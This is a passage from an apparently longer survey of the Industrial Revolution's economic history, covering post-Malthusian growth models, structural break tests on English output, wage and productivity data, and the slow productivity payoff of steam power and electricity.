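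Faster technical progress ends the Malthusian regime. In the post-Malthusian regime that follows, it affects family size in two opposing ways. Higher earnings let parents spend more time on children, but more schooling means each child takes more of that time. At first the effect of earnings is stronger, so population growth rises. Once potential income passes a threshold, further gains no longer add to the time parents give their children, but schooling keeps increasing, so families shrink. This demographic transition ends the post-Malthusian regime and begins modern growth. The model gives no firm prediction of where population growth will then settle.

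Galor and Weil concede in a footnote that their equations, taken literally, keep income per person flat throughout the post-Malthusian regime. Poor parents use every gain to spend more time with their children, which is not part of measured output. Galor and Weil call this an artefact, since parents who paid for schools would add to measured output. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that the equations leave out the source of the rising income that defines the stage.

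### When each region passed through the stage

Galor dates the regime in western Europe from the early nineteenth century to the end of that century. In poorer regions it began around 1900 or later. The table gives his figures in percent per year, mostly taken from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Region | Income per person, before | Income per person, after | Peak population growth | End of the regime |
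|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.15 (1500–1820) | 0.95 (1820–70) | 0.77 (1870–1913) | Late 19th century |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 0.34 (1500–1820) | 1.42 (1820–70) | 2.87 (1820–70) | Late 19th century |
| Latin America | 0.11 (1820–70) | 1.81 (1870–1913) | 2.73 (1950–73) | 1970s |
| Africa | 0.12 (1820–70) | 0.64 (1870–1913) | 2.73 (1973–98) | Not yet over in 2005 |

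Immigration accounts for much of the population growth in the second row. The situation described in the last column has also changed since Galor wrote. *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, which covers birth and death rates in 186 countries, finds that nearly every country has now begun or completed the transition to low fertility, and that later transitions have been faster.

The starting date of 1820 partly reflects the use of a single average for 1500–1820, which hides any acceleration within those three centuries. In Galor's more detailed figures for Europe, income per person grew by 0.1 percent a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.2 percent from 1700 to 1820. Population growth accounted for two thirds of output growth in both periods. In the United Kingdom, output grew by 1.1 percent a year and population by 0.7 percent between 1700 and 1820, so income per person and population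 were rising together well before Galor's starting date.

The post-Malthusian regime is better understood as a transition between growth modes than as a mode of its own, because its growth rates keep changing. In western Europe, population growth equaled 40 percent of output growth in 1820–70 and only 20 percent in 1929–90.

### A technology that needs no land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, reached modern growth by a different route. (The title pairs Malthus with Robert Solow, whose model describes modern economies.) Their economy, in a paper they published in final form in 2002, has two ways of making the same good. The old technology uses capital, labour and land, like a family farm. The new one uses only capital and labour, like a factory:

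old: Y₁ = A₁K₁ᵃL₁ᵇX¹⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ

new: Y₂ = A₂K₂ᵏL₂¹⁻ᵏ

K is capital, L is labour and X is land. A₁ and A₂ are the productivity of each technology, and the exponents are the shares of income that go to each input. People know both technologies from the start, but nobody builds a factory until it can pay the wages and capital costs that farms pay. With w for the wage and r for the cost of renting capital, factories become profitable when:

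A₂ > (r/k)ᵏ × (w/(1 − k))¹⁻ᵏ

In a Malthusian economy, population growth holds w and r constant, so the right-hand side is constant too. If A₂ keeps growing, however slowly, it must eventually pass this level. Hansen and Prescott therefore call the transition inevitable. Galor uses the same word for his own theory. Both disagree with Wrigley, who thought that England without coal would have stalled as Holland did.

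The two models predict different paths. In Hansen and Prescott's model, productivity grows at a constant rate within each technology, and income per person is flat until the first factory opens. National growth then speeds up because workers and capital move to the faster-growing technology, just as cotton's rising share lifted the British average. In their simulation, this move takes three generations of 35 years, after which income per person approaches a steady growth rate that doubles it every 35 years. In Galor and Weil's model, technical progress itself accelerates, slowly before the transition and quickly during it. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates fit Galor and Weil's model better in one respect, since English productivity grew slowly for two centuries before it sped up.

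Galor objects that Hansen and Prescott assume what a theory should explain. They take technical progress as given and make population growth first rise and then fall as income grows, following a pattern in historical data. Hansen and Prescott admit that they have no explanation for the later fall in population growth. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) answer in a follow-up, *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, that their model was meant to trace the consequences of technical progress, not its causes.

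Hansen and colleagues also fitted the model to England from 1245 to 1845, using Gregory Clark's data. In the simulation, factories use 12 percent of labour and 31 percent of capital in 1745, and more than 95 percent of each by the end of the nineteenth century. The speed of this switch follows from the model's assumptions about productivity, but the researchers set the starting date themselves. They gave A₂ a value of 25 in 1745 because that was the smallest whole number that made factories profitable.

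The date of the transition depends on the path Hansen and colleagues assumed for A₂, because nobody can observe the productivity of a technology that is not in use. Small differences in its growth shift the date by centuries. If A₂ had been 10 in 1245 and needed to reach 25, growth of 0.25 percent a year would have started the transition around 1611, and growth of 0.15 percent around 1856. A large change in farming did not affect the date. When Hansen and colleagues let farm productivity keep rising after its fifteenth-century peak, instead of falling as it did in Clark's data, population grew to match and factories still became profitable in 1745.

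The occupational records raise another difficulty for Hansen and Prescott. By the Cambridge count, 43 percent of men were already in the secondary sector in 1701, and a shoemaker's workshop takes up hardly any land. Hansen and Prescott could reply that leather and wool come from animals that need pasture, so these trades indirectly depended on land. But cotton mills depended on land in the same way, although the fields were abroad.

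### Population and income in Britain

Britain broadly fits the pattern of the post-Malthusian regime. Tepper and Borowiecki's figures show population growth more than quadrupling between 1700–60 and 1800–30, while growth of income per person rose slightly. Galor adds that the average woman had about 1 daughter who lived to child-bearing age in 1740 and about 1.5 in 1870. However, the fit is poor over shorter periods. Population growth doubled in 1760–80, when income per person did not grow, and slowed in 1830–60, when income was growing faster than ever and births had not yet begun to fall.

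Higher income also seems too weak to explain such a large rise in population growth. Income per person increased by about half between 1700 and 1830. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling income adds 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, so an increase of half should have added roughly 2 to 4 points, but the actual rise was about 12.

Hansen and colleagues ran into the same problem. They assumed a link between income and population growth at least three times as strong as Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate, yet England's actual population still outgrew their simulated one after 1750. Something other than income must have contributed. Falling death rates are one possible cause, since English life expectancy rose from about 30 to 40 years between 1740 and 1830. Galor and Weil attribute falling mortality to better living standards, but much of the improvement came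 while income grew slowly or not at all.

### When schooling rose

In Galor and Weil's model, rapid technical progress begins when parents start to educate their children. But British schooling rose too late to explain the first decades of the Industrial Revolution. Literacy hardly changed between 1750 and 1830, and the average schooling of male workers did not increase much until the 1830s, then tripled by the early twentieth century. People born in England and Wales in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of school, those born in 1852–56 averaged 5.2, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1.

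Galor accepts this timing. In his 2005 account, population size alone drives the first acceleration, and schooling matters only in a second phase of industrialization. He argues that the evidence supports the theory because Crafts and Harley also found only a moderate acceleration before 1830. The long rise in schooling fits the period after 1830, when output per hour grew much faster. But steam power spread in the same decades, and national figures cannot separate its effect from education's.

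The fall in births gives the theory better support. England's annual births fell from 154 per thousand women aged 15 to 44 in the 1870s to 109 in 1901–10, while the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Fertility began to fall at about the same time in western European countries with quite different incomes, which suggests that a change they shared, such as new industrial technology, mattered more than a particular level of income. France is an exception, because its births began to fall in the second half of the eighteenth century, well before its industry needed educated workers.

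If employers' demand for educated workers rose, those workers' pay should have risen relative to that of others. Galor concedes that there is no clear evidence of this. He replies that free or cheap public schools, especially after the Education Act of 1870, increased the supply of educated workers and held their pay down. This may be right, but it makes his explanation hard to test, since either rising or steady rewards for education would then fit it. It also attributes part of the rise in education to Parliament, while the model explains it entirely by parents' choices.

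### Calibration and population size

Lagerlof (2006), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, simulated Galor and Weil's model by replacing its general relationships with exact formulas and numbers. He chose values in line with historical data and similar models. In his simulation, population rises and falls in cycles that die out as the economy moves to modern growth. Galor takes this as evidence that the theory reproduces the historical record. The simulation shows that one set of plausible numbers can produce the right sequence of stages. But it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because a researcher who already knows the sequence can look for numbers that produce it.

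A more basic doubt concerns the scale effect, the assumption that a larger population makes technology advance faster. The economist Charles Jones argued in 1995 that steady technical progress depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. Modern growth supports him, since income per person in western Europe has risen at about 2 percent a year for a century even though the population has become much larger. Galor replies that all his results still hold if the scale effect vanishes once people are educated. This reply defends the theory for modern economies, but Galor calls the effect "essential" for the Malthusian period, when nothing else moves the economy towards the threshold.

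Michael Kremer's work on world population supports a scale effect in that period. England's history fits less well, because the country had about as many people in 1300 as in 1630, yet Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600 and steady growth afterwards. Ideas cross borders, so the relevant population may be that of Europe or the world, which more than doubled between 1500 and 1820. But a cause shared by the whole world cannot explain why Britain industrialised first, and China's population grew from 103 million to 381 million in the same period without an industrial revolution. Galor attributes such differences to geography, institutions, trade and historical accident, so the date of the transition in any one country depends largely on factors outside the model.

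## Which measures show a break, and when

Growth theory does not give a date for the transition, so historians have to look for it in records of output, wages and population. They have found break dates for national output and productivity ranging from 1582 to 1853. Some of this spread comes from the data, but much of it comes from how the tests are designed and whether they use total output or output per person.

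### How a break test works

A researcher who suspects that growth changed in year T fits a line that may bend in that year:

log of output = μ + βt + θD + γD(t − T) + error

Here t is the year, and D is 0 up to year T and 1 afterwards. β is the growth rate before T, γ is the change in that rate afterwards, and θ allows for a one-off jump in the level, like the one after the Black Death. If growth rises from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, β is 0.005 and γ is 0.015. The researcher then checks how much worse the line fits without θ and γ.

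Historians seldom know T beforehand, so many tests try every year and keep the one that fits best. Trying many years raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of forty independent trials has a 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. The real risk is lower because neighbouring years are not independent, but a search still needs a stricter threshold than a test of one year. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, requires a score above 25.1 for a model much like this one. A score of about 6 would be enough for a single year chosen in advance, in data where the effects of shocks soon fade.

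The test compares how well one straight line and two straight lines fit the series. One line also fits badly when growth speeds up a little every year, and the search for a break date will then return a date somewhere along the curve. So a significant break shows that growth changed, but not that it changed suddenly.

### Output per person and total output

Crafts and Mills applied this kind of model to Broadberry's reconstruction, which they extended to 1913. They chose the break dates by eye because the available search methods were not designed for trend lines that meet at each break, and tend to assume that one year's error is unrelated to the next year's.

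Their line for output per person turns upward in 1663, flattens in 1707 and steepens again in 1822. Output per person grew by about 45 percent in the 44 years after 1663, more than in the next 115 years. Growth in industrial output per person did not slow in 1707. It was 0.15 percent a year before 1663, 0.63 percent from 1663 to 1822, and 1.62 percent afterwards.

The 95 percent interval for annual growth in output per person is 0.21 to 0.33 percent from 1707 to 1822 and 0.97 to 1.09 percent after that. These intervals are good evidence that growth was faster in the mid-nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. But they are calculated with these dates fixed, so they cannot show that growth changed in 1822 rather than twenty years earlier or later.

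Total output, unlike output per person, shows no break in 1663. Crafts and Mills fitted it with a single trend of 0.60 percent a year from 1477 to 1781, followed by one of 2.04 percent. The spurt in output per person in 1663 therefore reflects a change in population, which stopped growing while total output continued at much the same pace. After 1781 total output grew faster, but population growth absorbed so much of the gain that the break in output per person came forty years later.

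For total output and total industrial output, Crafts and Mills preferred a curve after 1781 to a second straight line. Their coefficients imply that growth of total output jumped from about 0.6 to 1.35 percent in 1781, then climbed to a peak of 2.27 percent in 1857. Growth of industrial output jumped from about 0.7 to 1.9 percent and peaked at 2.99 percent in 1842. Roughly half of each acceleration came at once, and the rest took another sixty to seventy-five years. But the formula permits a jump only in 1781, so it could make a quick but gradual rise in the 1770s and 1780s look sudden.

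### Permanent shocks as a sign of a new epoch

David Greasley and Les Oxley proposed a different criterion in 1994. After a shock, such as a bad year, output may return to its old path or stay on a lower one permanently. They argued that the Industrial Revolution would count as a distinct epoch if shocks had permanent effects during it and temporary effects at other times. They found this pattern in industrial output, with shocks having permanent effects between 1780 and 1851.

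Crafts and Mills replied in the same year that an industrial revolution means a large rise in trend growth, whether or not shocks to output are permanent. They also argued that the shocks looked permanent because Greasley and Oxley had used a straight line as the trend. If the true trend curves, output stays on one side of a straight line for decades, and these long deviations look like permanent shocks.

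The newer data also show that whether shocks look permanent depends on the trend line chosen. Crafts and Mills could not rule out permanent shocks to industrial output in 1782–1851 when they used a straight line, but the shocks faded when they used a curve fitted to 1782–1913. Shocks to output per person likewise look permanent if one line has to cover everything after 1663, but temporary if the line may bend in 1707 and 1822. Crafts and Mills have the stronger argument here. Their reply removes one proposed sign of a separate epoch, but it does not undermine the evidence that growth rose.

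In 2013 Greasley and two colleagues fitted a model with exactly two breaks to Broadberry's estimates, joined to modern figures up to 2011. They dated the first break to 1582, about eighty years before Crafts and Mills's first, and the second to 1853, about thirty years after Crafts and Mills's last. A model with only two breaks in more than seven centuries cannot capture both the spurt after 1663 and the slowdown after 1707, so it averages over them. Crafts and Mills called the analysis superficial and noted that it did not report growth rates for the three periods.

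### Breaks in separate industries

National totals cannot show whether many industries accelerated or only a few. Pereira therefore looked for breaks in individual industries, mostly using the series that Walther Hoffmann collected for his index. If growth had been confined to cotton and iron, only those two should show breaks before 1800.

Of the 15 industries with results for 1750–1800, 13 had a break, and 11 of those grew faster afterwards. The table gives some examples, with growth in percent per year.

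| Industry | Break | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Linens | 1781 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Sugar | 1797 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Coal | None | – | – |

Crafts and Harley's index of industrial output shows a break in 1773, when its growth rose from 0.7 to 1.7 percent. Pereira concluded that growth was widespread. The evidence is less clear after 1800, because only 16 of 29 industries grew faster after their breaks, and some of those may just have been recovering from the Napoleonic Wars.

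The method makes breaks easy to find. It can detect only one break per series, so Pereira divided the data at 1800 and tested each half. An industry that accelerated smoothly for a century could then show a break in both halves. Pereira also allowed breaks very close to the ends of the data, and the figure of 8.4 percent for sugar covers only three years.

The breaks in woollen cloth and linens are better evidence because they came two or three decades before the data end. They support Temin's view that more than cotton and iron was changing. But the figures measure output, and Britain's population was also growing faster by then. Part of the extra cloth went to clothe more people, and weavers could have made it without becoming more productive.

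### Productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse and colleagues looked for breaks in productivity. Rearranged for changes over time, their equation linking the logarithms of wages (w), productivity (a) and labour (l) becomes:

change in a = change in w + α × change in l

Suppose the population doubles and wages stay the same. More workers on the same land should push wages down, so productivity must have risen enough to offset that. If α is 0.70, productivity rose by 62 percent.

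Comparing wages with population over the centuries would give a misleading α, because higher productivity also makes the population grow. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore used the Black Death, which reduced the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. They divided the rise in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the fall in log population and got an α of 0.70, meaning that one percent fewer workers raised wages by about 0.7 percent. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their level before the plague.

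They then allowed two breaks in productivity growth. They fixed one in 1810, to stand for the Industrial Revolution, and searched for the other between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but the evidence is spread over several decades. In their simplest model, there is a 59 percent probability that the first break came before the Civil War of the 1640s and a 73 percent probability that it came before 1680.

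The preferred estimates are 2 percent a decade until 1800, with a 95 percent range of 1 to 4 percent, and 5 percent a decade from 1810, with a 95 percent range of 3 to 8 percent. The size of the second increase is therefore very uncertain. The data are ten-year averages, so there are only six observations from 1810 onward.

### How the 1810 break shrank

Bouscasse and colleagues have published several versions of their results since 2021. Their estimate of growth before 1600 has stayed at zero, but their estimate of growth after the second break has ranged from 4 to 19 percent a decade.

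| Version | Second break | Importance of land | Growth from 1600 to second break, % per decade | Growth after, % per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1810, chosen by fit | Constant | 4 | 18 |
| November 2022 | 1760, fixed | Falls after 1760 | 3 | 4 |
| March 2023 | 1760, fixed | Falls after 1760 | 3 | 6 |
| 2025, simplest model | 1810, fixed | Constant | 4 | 19 |
| 2025, with capital | 1810, fixed | Constant | 3 | 16 |
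| 2025, preferred model | 1810, fixed | Falls after 1760 | 2 | 5 |

Adding capital makes a small difference, because machines and buildings then account for some of the growth. How much land matters makes a much larger difference. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and wages rose as well. That would have required a very large gain in productivity if land mattered as much as ever, but a smaller one if land mattered less, because the extra workers would then have lowered wages less. In the simple equation, doubling the population at constant wages requires productivity to rise by 62 percent when α is 0.70, but by 37 percent when α is 0.45, roughly the slope that the preferred model implies for 1860.

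The evidence that land became less important in production comes from rents. Labour and capital grew very rapidly after 1760, so competition for land should have driven rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the weight of land in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the date of the second break. In the 2023 version, with land's importance held constant, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated growth of 10 percent a decade after 1760, compared with 16 percent after 1810 in their similar 2025 model. The 1760 break averages the slower decades from 1760 to 1810 with the faster ones that followed. When the 2023 model allowed only one break, the probability was 54 percent that it fell in 1570–1670 and 39 percent that it fell in 1760–1860.

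These choices reversed the conclusion. In 2021 Bouscasse and colleagues wrote that the Industrial Revolution "was revolutionary" and said their results were closer to Deane and Cole's than to Crafts and Harley's. In the final version, which uses largely the same wage and population series, they attribute much of the faster output growth to the falling importance of land.

The lower figure only weakly supports gradualism, because output sped up just as much in either case. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether the escape from the limits of land counts as productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. Wrigley considers that escape to be the revolution itself. The final estimates do weaken the claim that workers and machines in general suddenly became much more productive after 1810.

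The weight on land is open to question. Bouscasse and colleagues note that Clark put land's share of income at about 20 percent before the Industrial Revolution. They reply that the slope α can exceed the income share if land and labour are poor substitutes, but on the figures they use, a slope of 0.70 still implies a share of 46 percent. With a slope of 0.20, productivity would have to rise by only 15 percent to keep wages constant while the population doubled, so growth after 1600 would look much slower.

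### Clark's estimates and real wages

Gregory Clark's income-side estimates show almost no productivity growth before the mid-nineteenth century. He acknowledged that the swings in his series imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the preindustrial economy unless measurement error explains them. Bouscasse and colleagues report that one swing, a drop of about 22 percent between the 1540s and the 1550s, came from a mistake in his 2010 series that he corrected in 2016. They also consider his land rents very noisy before the eighteenth century. Robert Allen separately estimates that farm productivity was 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, which is hard to reconcile with almost no growth in the economy as a whole.

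Clark's work gives some support to an early start. According to Crafts and Mills, he sees income per person growing slowly from about 1600, which makes the later break less sharp.

Real wages alone suggest a later date. In Clark's series for unskilled builders, they rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440, fell until 1600, and partly recovered in the seventeenth century. They slipped a little between 1730 and 1800, then rose sharply. Wage series by Charles Feinstein and Robert Allen place that last rise a few decades later. Historians call the stagnation Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued that employers were taking the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute it to population growth, which held wages down while productivity rose. In either case, wages are a poor guide to when productivity growth began.

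Casson and Fry (2011), in *Revolutionary change and structural breaks*, formally searched 22 English wage and price series for breaks in the average growth rate and in the size of the yearly swings. Most of the series run from the thirteenth or fourteenth century to the nineteenth or early twentieth. After adjusting for inflation, they found no breaks in average growth, but ten series had breaks in the size of the swings, mostly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The prices of iron, firewood, linen and hay became steadier between the 1530s and the 1590s. The wages of London craftsmen became more volatile in 1540 and less volatile in 1662.

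Casson and Fry link the steadier prices to improvements in trade and farming, but prices can become steadier without growth speeding up. The absence of breaks in average growth is also weak evidence against an industrial revolution. If wages typically move by 10 percent a year in either direction, their average growth over a century has a standard error of one percentage point. An increase in growth from zero to 1 percent a year, about the size of the change in output per person, would usually go undetected.

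### The dates side by side

The table sets the results together, with growth in percent per year.

| Measure | Break | Growth before and after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (Crafts and Mills) | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03, 0.84, 0.27, 1.03 | Dates chosen by eye |
| Industrial output per person (Crafts and Mills) | 1663, 1822 | 0.15, 0.63, 1.62 | Dates chosen by eye |
| Total output (Crafts and Mills) | 1781 | 0.60, 2.04 | A curve fits better after 1781 |
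| Total industrial output (Crafts and Mills) | 1781 | 0.67, 2.66 | A curve fits better after 1781 |
| Broadberry's estimates to 2011 (Greasley and colleagues) | 1582, 1853 | Not reported | Exactly two breaks in seven centuries |
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1600, 1810 | 0, 0.2, 0.5 | 1810 fixed in advance; size depends on land |
| Separate industries before 1800 (Pereira) | Mostly 1773–92 | Woollen cloth 0.6, 1.6; cotton yarn 3.1, 7.9 | One break per half-century, some near the end of the data |
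| Income-side productivity (Clark) | No formal test | No lasting rise from the 15th century to the mid-19th | Noisy rents |
| Builders' real wages (Clark) | About 1800, no formal test | Slight fall, then a sharp rise | Population growth hides productivity gains |
| 22 wage and price series (Casson and Fry) | None in average growth | – | Yearly swings too large |

Growth in output per person and productivity sped up in the seventeenth century and again in the early nineteenth. Total output growth did not speed up in the seventeenth century, because population growth slowed as output per person rose, but it sped up around 1780. The evidence for the seventeenth-century acceleration is not fully independent, since the estimates of output per person and productivity both rely on population figures from parish registers. None of the national measures has a break in 1760 unless the researchers imposed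 one, although patents turned upward at about that time.

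## The lag from invention to national growth

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but British productivity did not grow much faster until after 1830. Steam power is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and that prompts further inventions. Its largest measured effect on British productivity came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent and about a century and a half after Thomas Newcomen's first engine. This lag helps explain why patents turned upward in the late 1750s while national productivity did not.

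### Steam power from Newcomen to 1907

Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and for about seventy years steam engines did little else. *The Steam Revolution* (2021), an article on a history blog, explains that the engines that did drive machinery usually pumped water uphill, and the water turned a waterwheel as it ran back down. Engines that turned a shaft directly came into use in the 1780s, when cotton mills needed far more power.

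The table gives estimates from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), drawn mainly from a thesis by John Kanefsky. The costs are in the prices of the time. They are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, except the 1760 cost, which is for a Newcomen pump at a mine.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam's share of all power, including wind | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
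|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.00 (1910) |

Steam power matched water power only in 1830, partly because water power had more than doubled since 1760. At that point, steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services outside transport used hardly any.

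### How a large invention can barely register

In growth accounting, steam raises output per worker in two ways: each worker has more steam power, and steam power becomes cheaper to produce.

steam's contribution = engines' share of national income × growth of steam horsepower per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national income

Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, fast enough to double in 18 years. But the engines' share of national income, meaning the return their owners earned on them, was only 0.4 percent, so this growth added 3.9 × 0.004, or about 0.02 percentage points a year, to national growth. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew at the same rate, but the engines' share was now 2.2 percent, so the contribution was 0.09 points.

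In constant prices, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910. Across 9.659 million horsepower, that saving of £3.90 comes to about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of national income. Spread over the forty years, this equals about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. For 1800–30, Crafts assumed no saving because the cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell.

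The next table gives his results, with railways counted separately from stationary engines. The last column gives growth in output per hour from his 2019 accounts, for the nearest available years. All figures are in percentage points per year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam | Growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.29 |
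| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.11 (1830–56) |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 2.06 (1856–73) |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.06 (1873–1913) |

Steam's contribution rose and fell with national productivity growth, but after 1830 it was never more than about a fifth of that growth. Between 1800–30 and 1850–70, steam accounted for 0.36 points of a rise of almost 1.8 points. Steam fits the timing of the acceleration after 1830 but does not explain most of its size. The comparison is approximate because the steam figures are per worker and the periods differ slightly.

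Watt's own invention looks even less important in a different calculation. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated how much more Britain would have paid for the same power without it. Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that, by this estimate, national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower.

### Why steam took so long

For a long time the steam engine was inefficient. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and a Watt engine 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and very high pressure cut it to 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines paid a great deal for coal. Textile mills could not use them economically until the Lancashire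 boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked.

Old equipment also remained worth using. Suppose a new steam mill costs £100 a year to power and a new water mill £120, of which £80 pays for the dam and wheel. Someone building a mill should choose steam. But the owner of an existing water mill cannot recover the money spent on the dam and wheel, so continuing with water costs only £40 a year, less than switching to steam.

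Using American census records of flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaining Steam* that new mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills were to have switched to it. In their model, switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, and roughly 90 percent of that was the loss of waterworks that the owner could not easily resell.

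Old firms' reluctance to switch explains only part of the slow adoption of steam, because just 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Small new mills kept choosing water because a steam engine had high fixed costs, and those that grew then found it hard to switch. This pattern, which Hornbeck and colleagues call recurring lock-in, slowed adoption even though mills had little need to reorganize for steam, which turned the same millstones and saws as water did.

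Other uses of steam had to wait for further inventions and for people with the right skills. The power loom, for example, came into wide use only about fifty years after Cartwright's patent, once others had made it practical. The famous spinning machines did not depend on steam, because their inventors designed them for other power sources. Von Tunzelmann thought that if steam did much to advance textile technology, it did so only between 1847 and 1860. Engines also needed trained engineers to install and maintain them. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam was more productive where more mills already used it, which they attribute to the spread of local knowledge.

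Railways made their largest contribution to national growth much sooner, in 1850–70, only twenty to forty years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, because investors built the network so quickly. By 1855 railway capital equalled 30 percent of a year's national output. But the industry's small size limited its early effect. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year in 1830–50 and by only 5.9 percent in 1850–70, yet it added almost the same amount to national productivity growth in both periods, 0.14 and 0.12 percentage points. This was because railway profits had risen from 0.6 to 2.1 percent of national income. Better engines, track, brakes and signals then let companies run more and faster trains on the same lines. Trains covered about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s and 200 million by the mid-1870s.

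### Electricity and the layout of factories

Electricity is the best-known example of a delay caused by the need to reorganize work. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how the driveshaft determined where everything else went. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been, kept the shaft, and gained little.

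The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, often on a single floor, and workers could start and stop their machines independently. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that electric drive saved energy, but that raising output from the same capital and labour mattered more.

David (1990) used this history in *The Dynamo & the Computer* to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth in the 1980s. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. According to History News Network's account of his argument, productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity became a commercial product. The new factories required workers with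 more training and responsibility. The First World War and the immigration controls that followed it also pushed owners towards employing such workers by cutting off the supply of cheap, untrained labour.

Newer evidence suggests that reorganization may have been quicker than David thought. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared American industries between 1890 and 1940 by how much energy they had used before electrification and how close they were to early hydroelectric plants. It found that gains in output per worker were "rapid and long-lasting" and that organization changed soon after electrification.

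If most factories got electricity late, national growth could lag by decades even if each factory gained quickly once it was electrified. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, supports this explanation with records of North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers there needed long-distance transmission lines and lenders willing to finance the switch, and established firms had already put their money into older equipment. If the same was true elsewhere, the delay came more from slow adoption than from managers' failure to see what motors could do.

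### Whether later technologies paid off sooner

Crafts argues that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner and by more than the last. He puts the delay at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt's engine, and about 40 for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. The table compares yearly contributions to growth in output per worker, in percentage points. Spillovers are productivity gains elsewhere in the economy, such as those from redesigning a factory, for which the technology's makers and owners are not paid.

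| Technology | Contribution without spillovers | Estimated spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 | No estimate |
| Electricity, United States, 1899–1929 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Computing and telecommunications, United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 | No estimate |
| Computing and telecommunications, United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 | No estimate |

Computers contributed more to growth in 1974–90, when economists were complaining that they could not see any effect, than steam did in its best period. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, but Crafts calculates that this accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of the difference.

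The case for electricity is weaker. Its total of 0.54 points exceeds steam's only because it includes spillovers. Its shorter delay also depends on the starting date. Michael Faraday built a simple electric generator in 1831, about ninety years before electricity produced its surge. Commercial power stations came at a later stage in electricity's development than Watt's engine did in steam's, so comparing 40 years with 80 exaggerates how much the lag shortened.

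### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may also seem to respond slowly because statisticians miss part of what firms produce while adapting to a new technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that these firms have to train workers and design new ways of working. This is an investment, since it makes the firms more productive later, but national accounts mostly leave it out.

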